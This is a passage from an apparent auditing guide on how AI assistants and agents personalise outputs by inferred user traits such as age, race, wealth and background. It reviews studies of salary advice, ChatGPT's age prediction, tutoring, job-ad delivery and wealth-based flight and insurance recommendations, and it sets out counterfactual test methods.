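The choice of cue can affect the salary advice a user gets. Weeber and colleagues found that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users than for younger ones, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. The models may have assumed that older people have more experience. But such questions typically include the user's experience and education, so also using age can count experience twice or contradict what the user has said. A 25-year-old who mentions her age might ask an employer for less than a 55-year-old with the same qualifications.

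A general measure of similarity would not have revealed this, because two sets of recommendations can be almost perfectly correlated even when one group gets $5,000 less. Across the salary questions, the recommendations for any two cues had a correlation above 0.98, probably because the job and its location determine most of the recommended salary.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the direction of the race and gender salary gaps depended on the cue in all three models. The model's inference about the user mattered more than the identity the researchers had tried to signal. GPT-5.2's recommendations differed by about $1,200 depending on whether it inferred that the user was Black or White, after the researchers controlled for reading level and signalled race. Signalled race had no significant effect.

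### Which cues to test, and how many

An auditor should test at least three kinds of cue: a name, a real chat history and a stated identity. If the groups write differently, the auditor should also test dialect or writing style.

| Cue | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name in memory or profile | Information that a chatbot often has without the user mentioning it | The model may not connect the name with a group |
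| Real chat history | Something close to ordinary use | Topics and length vary along with identity |
| Stated identity | How the model treats users once it knows their group | May exaggerate differences for users who never mention it |
| Dialect or writing style | How the model treats people who write differently | Changes the request itself, and not everyone in a group writes that way |

Each kind of cue needs several versions. Weeber and colleagues used five names and five chat histories per group, which is a reasonable minimum. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names. A second list of names adds little, because different lists gave nearly the same results, so it is better to add another kind of cue.

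The auditor should place each cue where the real system would. If a company's chatbot stores names in memory, a test that puts the name in the user's message measures a different effect. The auditor should also record how often each cue occurs, since ChatGPT, for example, had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats in 2024. For a shopping agent, the most important cue may be a sign of wealth.

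Before interpreting a difference in responses, the auditor should ask the model which group it infers from each cue, and compare the cues' length, reading level and topics. If a chat history about medicine changes the health advice, the cause may be the topic rather than the user's race. Matching the histories by topic would help separate the two effects.

The results for each cue should stay separate, because an average can hide a problem. If stating an age lowers the recommended salary by $5,000 and giving a name has no effect, the average is a $2,500 drop, which describes neither group of users.

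## Checking how users are sorted by age, ability and occupation

A cue can change which answers, tools or offers the system makes available to a user, as well as how it words an answer, by putting the user into a category. When Dana's insurance assistant classified her as a "first-time buyer", that classification also determined whether she would get the full comparison tool. Assigning roles to users is a kind of classification, and its errors harm the people it misclassifies.

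### From a probability to a role

A classifier usually produces a probability, such as a 20% chance that a user is under 18. The operator sets a threshold, and anyone at or above it gets the minors' version of the service, while everyone else gets the adult version. Two users with nearly identical scores can therefore get different versions.

A low threshold restricts many adults, while a high one misses many minors. Let M be the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and A the harm of treating an adult as a minor. For a user whose probability of being a minor is p, restricting the account does less expected harm than leaving it alone when

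p × M > (1 − p) × A

so the best threshold is A / (A + M). If the operator considers missing a minor nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the probabilities are accurate, nine in ten of the users who score exactly 10% are adults, and the system restricts them all.

Using one threshold for everyone does not guarantee equal error rates, because the signals may separate adults from minors less well in some groups. Suppose a service has a million adult users in two equal groups:

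| | Group A | Group B | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly treated as minors | 15,000 (3%) | 30,000 (6%) | 45,000 (4.5%) |
| Correctly treated as adults | 97% | 94% | 95.5% |

The service can truthfully report that it classifies 95.5% of adults correctly, but it would report the same figure if the error rate were 4.5% in both groups. If group B made up only 100,000 of the million adults, the reported accuracy would rise to 96.7%, although adults in group B would still have a 6% risk of being misclassified.

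### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later, so an account may lose its adult status after months of use. When OpenAI is unsure or has incomplete information, it defaults to the restricted version, which has the same effect as a low threshold for treating users as minors.

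Since August, that version has had its own name and more features. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it includes Study Mode, which guides users through a problem instead of just solving it, and reminders that can redirect users to it when they seem to be taking shortcuts with homework. Users also get less graphic violence, less content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and less sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult novelist placed in this version might be unable to act out a violent scene with the chatbot. However, OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts.

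Users whose accounts move to the teen version get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can see their age category in the account settings. To contest it, an adult gives a company called Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

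In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to OpenAI's help page, the availability of verification "varies by account". Adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version. Others have to check whether the option is available, so an adult whose account began in the teen version may be able to correct the error only by writing to OpenAI.

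### How often the prediction is wrong

Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives an error rate for adults or minors, overall or by group. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Decoder, that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people.

There is no comparable figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version and worried about how leaving it would affect their privacy, but such complaints cannot show how common the mistake is. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because most users are adults. If the service in the example above also had 100,000 minors and missed 12% of them, its teen version would contain 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults,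 so about a third of the people in it would be there by mistake.

Testers have studied the opposite error more closely. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version. Fowler (2026) describes the same test from inside the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. Eventually they told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT discussed what 13-year-olds are like, but the accounts kept their adult status.

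A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time, and testers may not use an account at the hours a child would. Still, the result shows that one product can hold two conflicting user models. The chatbot responded as if to a 13-year-old, while the age classifier treated the account as an adult's. An auditor who checked only the conversation would have concluded that ChatGPT had correctly identified the user's age.

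Without published rates by group, auditors have to decide whom to test. Adults back at school, teachers who ask about homework and parents who share an account with a child are sensible choices, because their topics may resemble a teenager's. Older adults need a separate test, since the model that Zaman and Garimella studied misjudged the age group of everyone aged 45 or over.

### Child safety and the cost to adults

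OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. A good argument for this is that a conversation that encourages self-harm can do a child permanent damage, whereas an adult who loses access to some role play can get it back by verifying their age. If mistaking a minor for an adult does much more harm than mistaking an adult for a minor, it is acceptable to mistake many adults for minors.

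The argument depends on the teen version protecting teenagers. The institute's evidence on this is mixed. Fowler reports that ChatGPT refused sexual role play and, after the August launch, more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of its replies after the launch, down from 33% before. Wrongly restricting adults is harder to justify if the restrictions do little to protect minors.

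It also assumes that adults can leave easily. Leaving is harder for people who have no valid ID, or who do not want to send a picture of their face to a company they have never heard of. For them, A is larger than the operator may suppose. An easy appeal lowers A, which justifies a lower threshold, so an operator that wants to be cautious about children has a reason to make appeals easier for adults.

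The teen role also combines many restrictions, each with its own A and M, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit them all. Suggesting a break barely inconveniences an adult, so it could start at a low probability that the user is a minor. Limiting how an adult can discuss self-harm may burden them much more, so it should require stronger evidence.

Appeals help less when a child is mistakenly placed in the adult version. A minor can report the mistake and verify their age, but a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so, and OpenAI does not let parents do it on a child's behalf.

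### Teaching material chosen by background

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models acting as tutors use a student's background to judge how much the student already knows. They told each model that it was teaching, for example, a low-income or physically disabled student. In one task, the model chose among explanations written at different levels, and in another, it wrote its own. The prompts asked for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge, but described neither.

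The researchers found differences for every kind of background they tested, with the highest scores for income and disability. The direction of the differences depended on the task. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for others, but wrote simpler explanations for them. When it explained exchange rates, it used the example of swapping apples for oranges with a low-income student and international business with a high-income one. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students, and less than 20% of the time for every other group.

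These scores do not show how large the differences were, because Weissburg and colleagues divided each one by the spread among related groups. If three income groups got explanations with average levels of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02, their scores would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as if the average levels were 2, 3 and 4.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to invented Indian and American students, whose profiles combined traits such as income, disability and type of college. They used readability formulas to measure the explanations' reading level in US school grades. Income made a significant difference in all four models. On Indian engineering entrance problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.2 for high-income American students and 10.6 for low-income ones. The gap between the most and least privileged combinations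 of traits reached 2.55 grades. Race and caste alone rarely had a significant effect.

The paper's results for students taught in English and those taught in Indian languages are harder to interpret. It reports small effects overall, but a gap of more than 2.6 grades at India's most selective engineering colleges.

A readability score measures an explanation's style, so it is also a poor guide to whether the explanation is good. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5 explained a circuit problem at grade 18.7 for a wealthy student from a top college, and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. Both explanations found the voltage across a capacitor by subtracting the lamp's voltage from the supply voltage, which is wrong for alternating current. Neither study tested whether students learned less from simpler explanations.

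*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring teaching. Five models tutored the same simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry, and only the tutor received information about the student's background. Another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, gave away answers, broke problems into steps, suggested a next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone. Differences were largest when the student was described as an immigrant or a non-native English speaker, and smaller for gender and income.

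The researchers measured each difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group did better on balance, and then averaged the absolute values. These averages do not show which group got better teaching, and they are above zero even for a fair tutor because chance differences no longer cancel out. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.09 with 100 questions on which the two groups' scores differed, and about 0.23 with 15. The largest average across the five teaching measures for any kind of background was 0.28, for DeepSeek's physics tutoring by first language. That is probably more than chance, but many values near the researchers' threshold of 0.10 may not be.

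More capable tutors were not consistently fairer. Llama 3.1 8B looked the fairest when it was told the student's background directly, but showed one of the largest differences when given only a name. Special training in tutoring made one model's tone more even in physics and chemistry, but increased its differences by first language in all three subjects. In a separate test where the student stated a gender, telling the tutor the wrong one usually widened the gap between boys and girls.

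An AI tutor could give a student two or three practice problems instead of guessing the student's level from details such as income or first language. The answers would reveal more about the student's level, and the student could see why the system chose it.

### Who sees a job advertisement

Job advertising sorts people by the work they seem likely to want. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook with identical target audiences and budgets. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience about 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one about 85% female. The researchers also ran ads with images so transparent that only software could detect them. Delivery was still skewed, so people's reactions to the images could not explain it.

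One objection was that men and women might differ in their qualifications for these jobs. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed it by pairing ads for jobs that had the same requirements but were at employers with different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers were more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

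A platform can produce this result even if nobody tells it to target by sex. Suppose an employer will pay €1 for each click on an ad for a mechanic's job. From past behaviour, the platform predicts a 2% chance that Peter will click and a 1% chance that Maria will. Showing the ad to Peter is then worth €0.02 to the platform, and showing it to Maria is worth €0.01. If a rival ad is worth €0.015 for either of them and the platform shows each person the more valuable ad, Peter sees the job and Maria doesn't, even though she is predicted to be half as likely as he is to click on it.

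Deleting the field for sex would change little, because the pages Peter and Maria follow can act as proxies for it. A feedback loop then preserves the skew, since women who never see the ad cannot click on it. Prices can also skew who sees the ad. If shops pay more to reach women, a job ad can lose the auction to reach Maria even when she is as likely to click as Peter.

European equality bodies have since treated such skews as discrimination. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on February 18, 2025 that Facebook's algorithm mainly showed "typically female professions" to women. The institute held that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case.

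The institute found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. A complainant therefore does not have to prove that Meta intended to treat women differently. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira notes that the Dutch legislation is based partly on EU equal treatment law, so the same reasoning could apply in other member states.

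France's Défenseur des Droits, the national rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Kumararajah reports in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that Facebook had shown ads for mechanics almost exclusively to men and ads for preschool teachers mainly to women, and that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body's decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, so their effect depends on whether Meta cooperates or someone goes to court.

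### Measuring the errors and what they cost

To measure error rates by group, an auditor needs people whose correct category is known. For age, outsiders can recruit adults and ask them to check the category in their ChatGPT settings. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6% requires about 750 adults per group. The auditor should separately count adults who have already verified their age, because their category may be correct even if the prediction was wrong. Appeal counts can't replace this test because they leave out people who don't notice the mistake and people who dislike the remedy too much to appeal.

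Auditors can check a tutor by comparing the level it chooses for each student with the level that student reaches on a short test. They can check job ads by running paired ads at the same time, with the same requirements, audience and budget, and comparing who sees each one.

The auditor should then list the harm each mistake could do. An adult wrongly given the teen version may lose a feature for an afternoon, whereas a woman who is never shown a better-paid job may lose years of higher earnings. If the system overestimates a student's level, the student may give up.

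An appeal process helps only if people can use it, so the auditor should record how many wrongly classified people in each group try to appeal and how many succeed. People like Maria cannot contest job ads they never saw, so the platform has to find those errors itself. This is why the Dutch institute's point about monitoring matters.

Finally, the auditor should measure how long people stay in the wrong role. If 3% of adults in group A spend two days in the wrong role and 6% in group B spend 20 days, group A loses 6 days per 100 adults and group B loses 120. Group B's error rate is twice as high, but it loses 20 times as much time. A system that repeats its predictions can also undo a successful appeal, so a confirmed correction should override later guesses, as it does when an adult verifies their age with ChatGPT. A tutor, however, should keep testing a student's level, because it changes.

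## Checking whether inferred wealth or background changes the options shown

An assistant can put two users in the same role and still show them different options. If Dana and a wealthier newcomer both count as first-time buyers, the insurance assistant might choose from the same forty plans but show her three cheap ones and him three expensive ones. To detect this, an auditor has to control what the assistant can choose from.

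### How to audit the options

1. Build a fixed inventory, with the same items at the same prices for every user.
2. Run a counterfactual test in which only the context about the user changes, such as a profile or an inbox.
3. Record each recommended item, its price and its quality, such as the deductible or the cabin class.
4. Send the request with no context about the user, to see whose options move.
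5. Repeat the runs for each user, to see how much the options change by chance.

On a live site, prices change between searches, and an item may be missing because the search never found it. A fixed inventory removes both problems.

The main measure is the discrimination gap for a given request:

discrimination gap = average price recommended to users who seem wealthy − average price recommended to users who seem poor

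Suppose the insurance assistant recommends plans averaging $520 a month to wealthy users and $390 to poor ones, a gap of $130. If the average with no context is $400, $120 of the gap comes from more expensive plans for the wealthy and only $10 from cheaper plans for the poor. Without the run with no context, the auditor might have assumed that the assistant was mainly keeping good plans from poor users.

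The run with no context shows whose suggestions changed, but it is not a neutral baseline. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for universities and neighbourhoods in the United States. When users stated that they were Black, Hispanic or Asian, the models suggested places with more people of that race. Hints, such as a mention of volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities, had a smaller effect. White users got much the same suggestions whether or not they stated their race, so the default answers already resembled those for White users.

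An auditor can allow for chance by using the method in Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. The method compares the overlap between different users' options with the overlap between two batches of runs for the same user. If two batches for Dana have only half their plans in common, then having half her plans in common with a wealthier user is not a sign of unequal treatment.

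### Thirteen models and 32 users called Alex

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) reports about 325,000 runs of this kind with 13 models. Each model acted as a personal agent that searched a catalogue and recommended five items. The three catalogues had 200 options each: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans in one Colorado postcode ($85 to $1,350 a month), and PhD programmes in computer science (from a net cost to the student of $61,000 a year to a net gain of $20,000).

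The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, by combining two levels of each of five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every wealthy Alex therefore had a poor counterpart with the same other four traits. The requests did not indicate the user's wealth. Some included no preference, while others specified the cheapest option, the best quality or a price under a set limit (for PhD programmes, full funding).

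The table shows the discrimination gap for six of the models when the agent could look up the user's whole profile, averaged over all four kinds of request.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid runs |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
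| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every catalogue where they had enough valid runs. The researchers dropped five of the 39 combinations of model and catalogue, all involving Gemini models, because the agents too often made up items or prices.

Compared with runs that had no context, flights cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer users. Insurance plans cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. Someone like Dana would therefore have seen plans that cost about the same as those an agent would recommend if it knew nothing about her.

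The options differed in more than price. Wealthy users tended to see better cabins, insurance with lower deductibles and higher-ranked universities, while poorer users saw cheap flights and fully funded programmes.

Within the GPT-5 family, the flight gap grew with model size, from $13 for the smallest model to $74 for the middle one and $107 for the largest. Access to financial data did not always lead to a large gap. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs but hardly changed its flight recommendations, while Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138.

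Here the prices stay the same and only the selection changes, so laws that make sellers disclose personalized prices may not apply. No airline or insurer paid for placement, so this result differs from the finding that chatbots show sponsored flights more often to wealthy users.

### Wealth inferred from e-mails

In other runs, the agent had no profile and could only read the user's inbox. It held ten e-mails, two for each trait, with the same subject lines for everyone. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", a wealthy Alex had $847,000 in capital gains and a poor Alex had $31,400 in wages. The researchers varied how many e-mails the agent could open. The flight gaps were:

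| Model | No e-mails opened | Up to two | All ten | Full profile instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −$2 | $248 | $59 | $198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −$1 | $175 | $91 | $177 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0 | $149 | $41 | $92 |
| GPT-5 | $1 | $68 | $23 | $107 |

When the agent could read the whole inbox, the gap was on average about a third as large as when it had the full profile. The gap was often larger when the agent could open only two e-mails than when it could read them all. In 97% of the two-e-mail runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial e-mails first. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the other e-mails dilute the signal when the agent can read more. Limiting how much an agent reads is therefore a poor safeguard if the agent chooses what to read, and an audit should test several limits.

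A tax statement comes close to stating a person's wealth. The experiment is good evidence that agents carry financial facts into an unrelated task, but weaker evidence that they can infer wealth from subtle hints. Real inboxes also hold thousands of messages, which could obscure the signs of wealth or add many more.

### The request for the cheapest flight

When two users who differ only in inferred wealth ask for the cheapest flight, the system should show them the same five flights, so the gap between their results should be zero.

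Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who made this request and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. These smaller gaps may be partly noise, since gaps of up to $17 appeared even when the researchers hid users' finances. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly let wealth override the instruction.

Opus had the largest overall flight gap in the first table, at $198, but almost no gap when users asked for the cheapest flight. Most of the $198 must therefore come from users who wanted comfort or stated no preference. This makes Opus's behaviour easier to defend than Gemini's, even though its overall gap is larger.

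A model may recommend something more expensive than the cheapest option for reasons other than the user's wealth. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), three newer models chose five flats for invented New York renters from lists of 120 real listings. When renters gave no personal details and said that rent mattered most, the flats that GPT-5.6 Luna chose still cost about $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones. Telling the model to "minimize monthly rent first" did not help. Such a weakness raises prices for everyone, so it is measured by the distance from the cheapest option, while the discrimination gap measures whether some users fare worse than others.

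A numerical limit narrowed the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to the user's wealth, whereas $200 means the same for everybody.

Part of the improvement follows from the price limit itself, because the gap cannot exceed $109 if every recommended flight costs between $91 and $200. An agent could respect the limit and still show $190 flights to wealthy users and $95 flights to poorer ones. A price limit protects users from the worst overspending, but it does not ensure that they see the best deal. In Lo's main test, GPT-5.6 Luna exceeded the renter's budget in only 0.08% of recommendations but was poor at finding the lowest rents.

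### Why hiding a trait can widen the gap

Priyanshu and colleagues also blocked one trait at a time. Hiding finances left flight gaps between −$11 and $17 across all 13 models. Hiding any other trait usually left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When they hid employment, the insurance gap rose from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5. (The paper's text also gives $151 for GPT-5.5, but its table lists $171, which matches the 40% increase the paper reports.) GPT-5-mini's insurance gap instead fell from $124 to $105.

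The researchers suspect that agents give more weight to the signals that remain. This could happen, for example, if an agent scores each user's wealth by averaging whichever of two signals it can see, finances and employment, where 1 means rich and 0 means poor.

| User | Both visible | Employment hidden | Finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy executive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wealthy hourly worker | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
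| Indebted executive | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Indebted hourly worker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for wealthy minus average for indebted | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding employment doubles the gap, because the agent no longer sees the jobs that contradict some users' finances. Hiding finances closes the gap, but only because half of each group are executives. If 80% of wealthy people and 20% of indebted people were executives, as might be true of real customers, hiding finances would leave a gap of 0.6, because employment would be a proxy for wealth.

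The 32 users were balanced in the same way as the table, so hiding their finances was almost certain to close the gap. A company that deletes its customers' income data should not expect the same result. It should also calculate a separate gap for every trait, because in the last column the agent treats wealthy and indebted users equally on average but still scores executives far above hourly workers.

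### Might wealthier users want the better seats?

Many wealthy travellers would happily pay for a direct flight or a wider seat, and a human travel agent who knew them might suggest one. Poorer travellers may be glad to see cheap flights first. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a gap between the options shown to richer and poorer users does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. But they argue that a user who asks for the cheapest option has already said what they want, and that using an e-mail about someone's pension to choose a flight violates contextual integrity, even if the traveller likes the seat.

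The first reply is convincing, but it covers only one kind of request. The second reply depends on what people expect when they connect an inbox to an assistant. Most would probably want it to notice a frequent-flyer number, but far fewer would expect it to take their tax return into account.

When a request states no preference, the objection to the agents is statistical discrimination. They suggest business class because rich people tend to buy it, when past bookings or asking the user would provide better evidence. In these runs, the agents mostly guessed that wealthy people wanted to spend more. Wealthy users' options moved up 36 percentile points in the price ranking compared with runs that had no context, while poorer users' options moved down about two.

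Lo offers a way to detect some losses without knowing what users prefer. A recommended flat is "strictly dominated" if another flat in the same list is at least as good on rent, commute and number of bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. GPT-5.6 Luna's recommendations were dominated 39% of the time. That rate ranged from 18% to 51% as the number of suitable flats changed, so it is useful only for comparing users who choose from the same inventory. If wealthy travellers were recommended dominated flights more often than poorer ones, a taste for comfort could not explain the difference, provided the comparison covered everything travellers care about.

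The flight and insurance results come from invented users who each made a single request, whereas a real traveller could reply "too expensive" and get a second list. The invented users were either very well off or struggling, which probably makes the signal clearer than it would be for most people. All the agents had the same neutral instructions, and the researchers did not test long-term memory or an instruction to ignore wealth. The experiment shows that many models respond to wealth, but it does not measure how much real customers overpay.

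### University suggestions by social class

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three small open models. They invented 360 students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. Each student asked for three master's programmes with "a good chance of acceptance", and the researchers repeated every request ten times. They scored each suggested university by its place in the QS world ranking, from 1 for the top university to 0 for those unranked or ranked 1,200th or lower.

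| Economic class stated | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Low | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Mistral's score for high-class students corresponds to a university ranked about 44th, and its score for low-class students to one ranked about 513th. Tuition is a fair reason to suggest different universities to a student with little money. But these students had asked where they were likely to get in, and being poor does not make someone a weaker applicant. Suggestions based on class can also leave out prestigious universities that offer scholarships.

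The students stated their class in the request, so this experiment does not test inference. Because the models could name any university, it is impossible to list the suitable ones they left out. Still, the results point in the same direction as those for PhD programmes, where wealthier users tended to see higher-ranked universities. A fixed catalogue would allow a stricter test of whether the agent left out fully funded programmes that ranked higher than the ones it showed to poorer students.

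### Restaurants, a friend's name and a place of worship

Such effects predate today's chatbots. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, tested a restaurant recommender built on the language model BERT and trained on Yelp reviews from seven North American cities. They asked it to book a table for a friend whose name was associated with either Black or white Americans. Of its suggestions in the lowest price band, 69% came from requests with Black-associated names and 31% from those with white-associated names.

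Those percentages are shares of the cheapest suggestions. They do not mean that 69% of the suggestions for Black-associated names were cheap. White-associated names received more of the suggestions in the two highest price bands.

Users who mentioned coming from a synagogue or a law office also got more expensive suggestions on average than users who mentioned coming from a mosque or a convenience store. None of these details was about the user's preferences for food or price. Shen and colleagues could not tell whether the associations came from BERT's original training or from the Yelp reviews.

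### Where the findings agree, and the rental searches that differ

The flight, insurance, university and restaurant studies all found that signs of wealth or status tend to lead to more expensive or more prestigious suggestions. Evidence on race and housing is more mixed.

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend postcodes in four US cities to home buyers who stated their race. Some models directed buyers towards areas where more people of their own race lived, and usually more models did so when buyers added a lifestyle preference. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed Black families mainly to majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which had high poverty or unemployment. They directed other families with the same preferences mostly to the North Side. When buyers gave a budget and a distance limit, the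 models mostly showed no such pattern, except in Houston.

Lo found that the flats shown barely changed when renters had names associated with Black or white Americans, or mentioned a housing voucher, which helps people on low incomes pay rent. Of 48 comparisons with renters who gave no such details, 47 showed no significant difference. The exception favoured renters with a voucher, who were shown flats by Claude Opus 5 that were $27.60 a month closer in rent to the cheapest ones.

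Lo did not count even that as bias, because a preset rule disregards any effect of identity smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The rule helps avoid mistaking noise for discrimination, but it is too strict to use alone, because individual runs can vary by hundreds of dollars while one group still pays an average of $30 more each month. Lo also acknowledges that the test would probably have missed differences of about $50 a month. An auditor should report the average difference and its margin of error alongside the variation between runs.

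Models may use a person's background to fill in whatever a request leaves open, which would explain most of these results. A request for "a good area for a family" leaves a lot open, whereas Lo's renters gave a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute, and the models chose from a list. Price limits also narrowed the flight gap for most capable models. But the studies also used different cues, and a name reveals much less about someone's money than a tax return does. Only Priyanshu and colleagues compared open and tightly specified requests using the same users and inventory, and they did not vary race. An audit for racial differences should therefore include both kinds of request.

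## Comparing the explanations given to different users

Two users can see the same insurance plan and still get unequal help if one reads about its high deductible and the other reads only that the monthly price is low. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the explanations as well as the plans.

### What an explanation is for

An explanation can justify a recommendation, give the user facts to choose with, or persuade the user to accept it. These aims can conflict. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) cites experiments by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff in which personalized explanations made users more satisfied but lowered the measured quality of their decisions.

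Users can easily be given unequal reasons when one program picks the item and another writes the explanation. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a recommender chooses a film and a language model explains the choice. The language model is given the film's title and the user's viewing history, age, gender and occupation, and is prompted for reasons why the customer "needs to watch this movie". Two users can therefore get the same film with different reasons. Both reasons may be wrong about why the recommender chose the film, because the language model is never given the recommender's calculation.

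### Real reasons and useful reasons

Whether an explanation gives the real reason for a recommendation is a separate question from whether it helps each group of users equally. A health insurance site might recommend a plan because many people in the user's postcode bought it, but saying so wouldn't help a user who needs to know whether the plan covers her doctor. Telling her that it does would help, even if the site had ranked the plan on price alone.

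The auditor can check whether a reason is real by changing the fact it cites. If the auditor removes Dana's doctor from the plan and the site still ranks that plan first, the doctor was probably not the deciding factor. The model's own account is not enough evidence. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models' answers followed stereotypes that their written reasoning did not mention.

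### The fixed-item comparison

To check whether explanations are equally useful, the auditor can run a counterfactual test with the item held fixed:

1. Choose one item, list its facts, and tell the system to explain that item to everyone.
2. Collect several explanations for each group, using different names or histories, and several with no cue about the user.
3. Score each one without knowing who received it. Count its words, checkable facts, drawbacks, hedges such as "may" and appeals to stereotypes, and measure its reading level.
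4. Compare the differences between groups with the differences within them.
5. Ask real readers questions about the item, and compare how many people in each group answer correctly.

Suppose the assistant recommends the same plan to Dana and to Robert, a consultant who seems wealthier. It tells Dana, "This plan is perfect for a tight budget. At only $310 a month, it gives you the cover you need and leaves you money for other things."

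Robert reads: "This plan costs $310 a month, but you would pay the first $7,000 of most care each year. It covers 60 local doctors and no specialists outside the county. It may suit you if you rarely need care and have savings for a large bill."

| Measure | Dana | Robert |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 27 | 45 |
| Words per sentence (a rough guide to reading level) | 13.5 | 15 |
| Checkable facts about the plan | 1 | 4 |
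| Drawbacks | 0 | 2 |
| Hedges | 0 | 1 |
| Appeals to a guess about the user | 1 | 0 |

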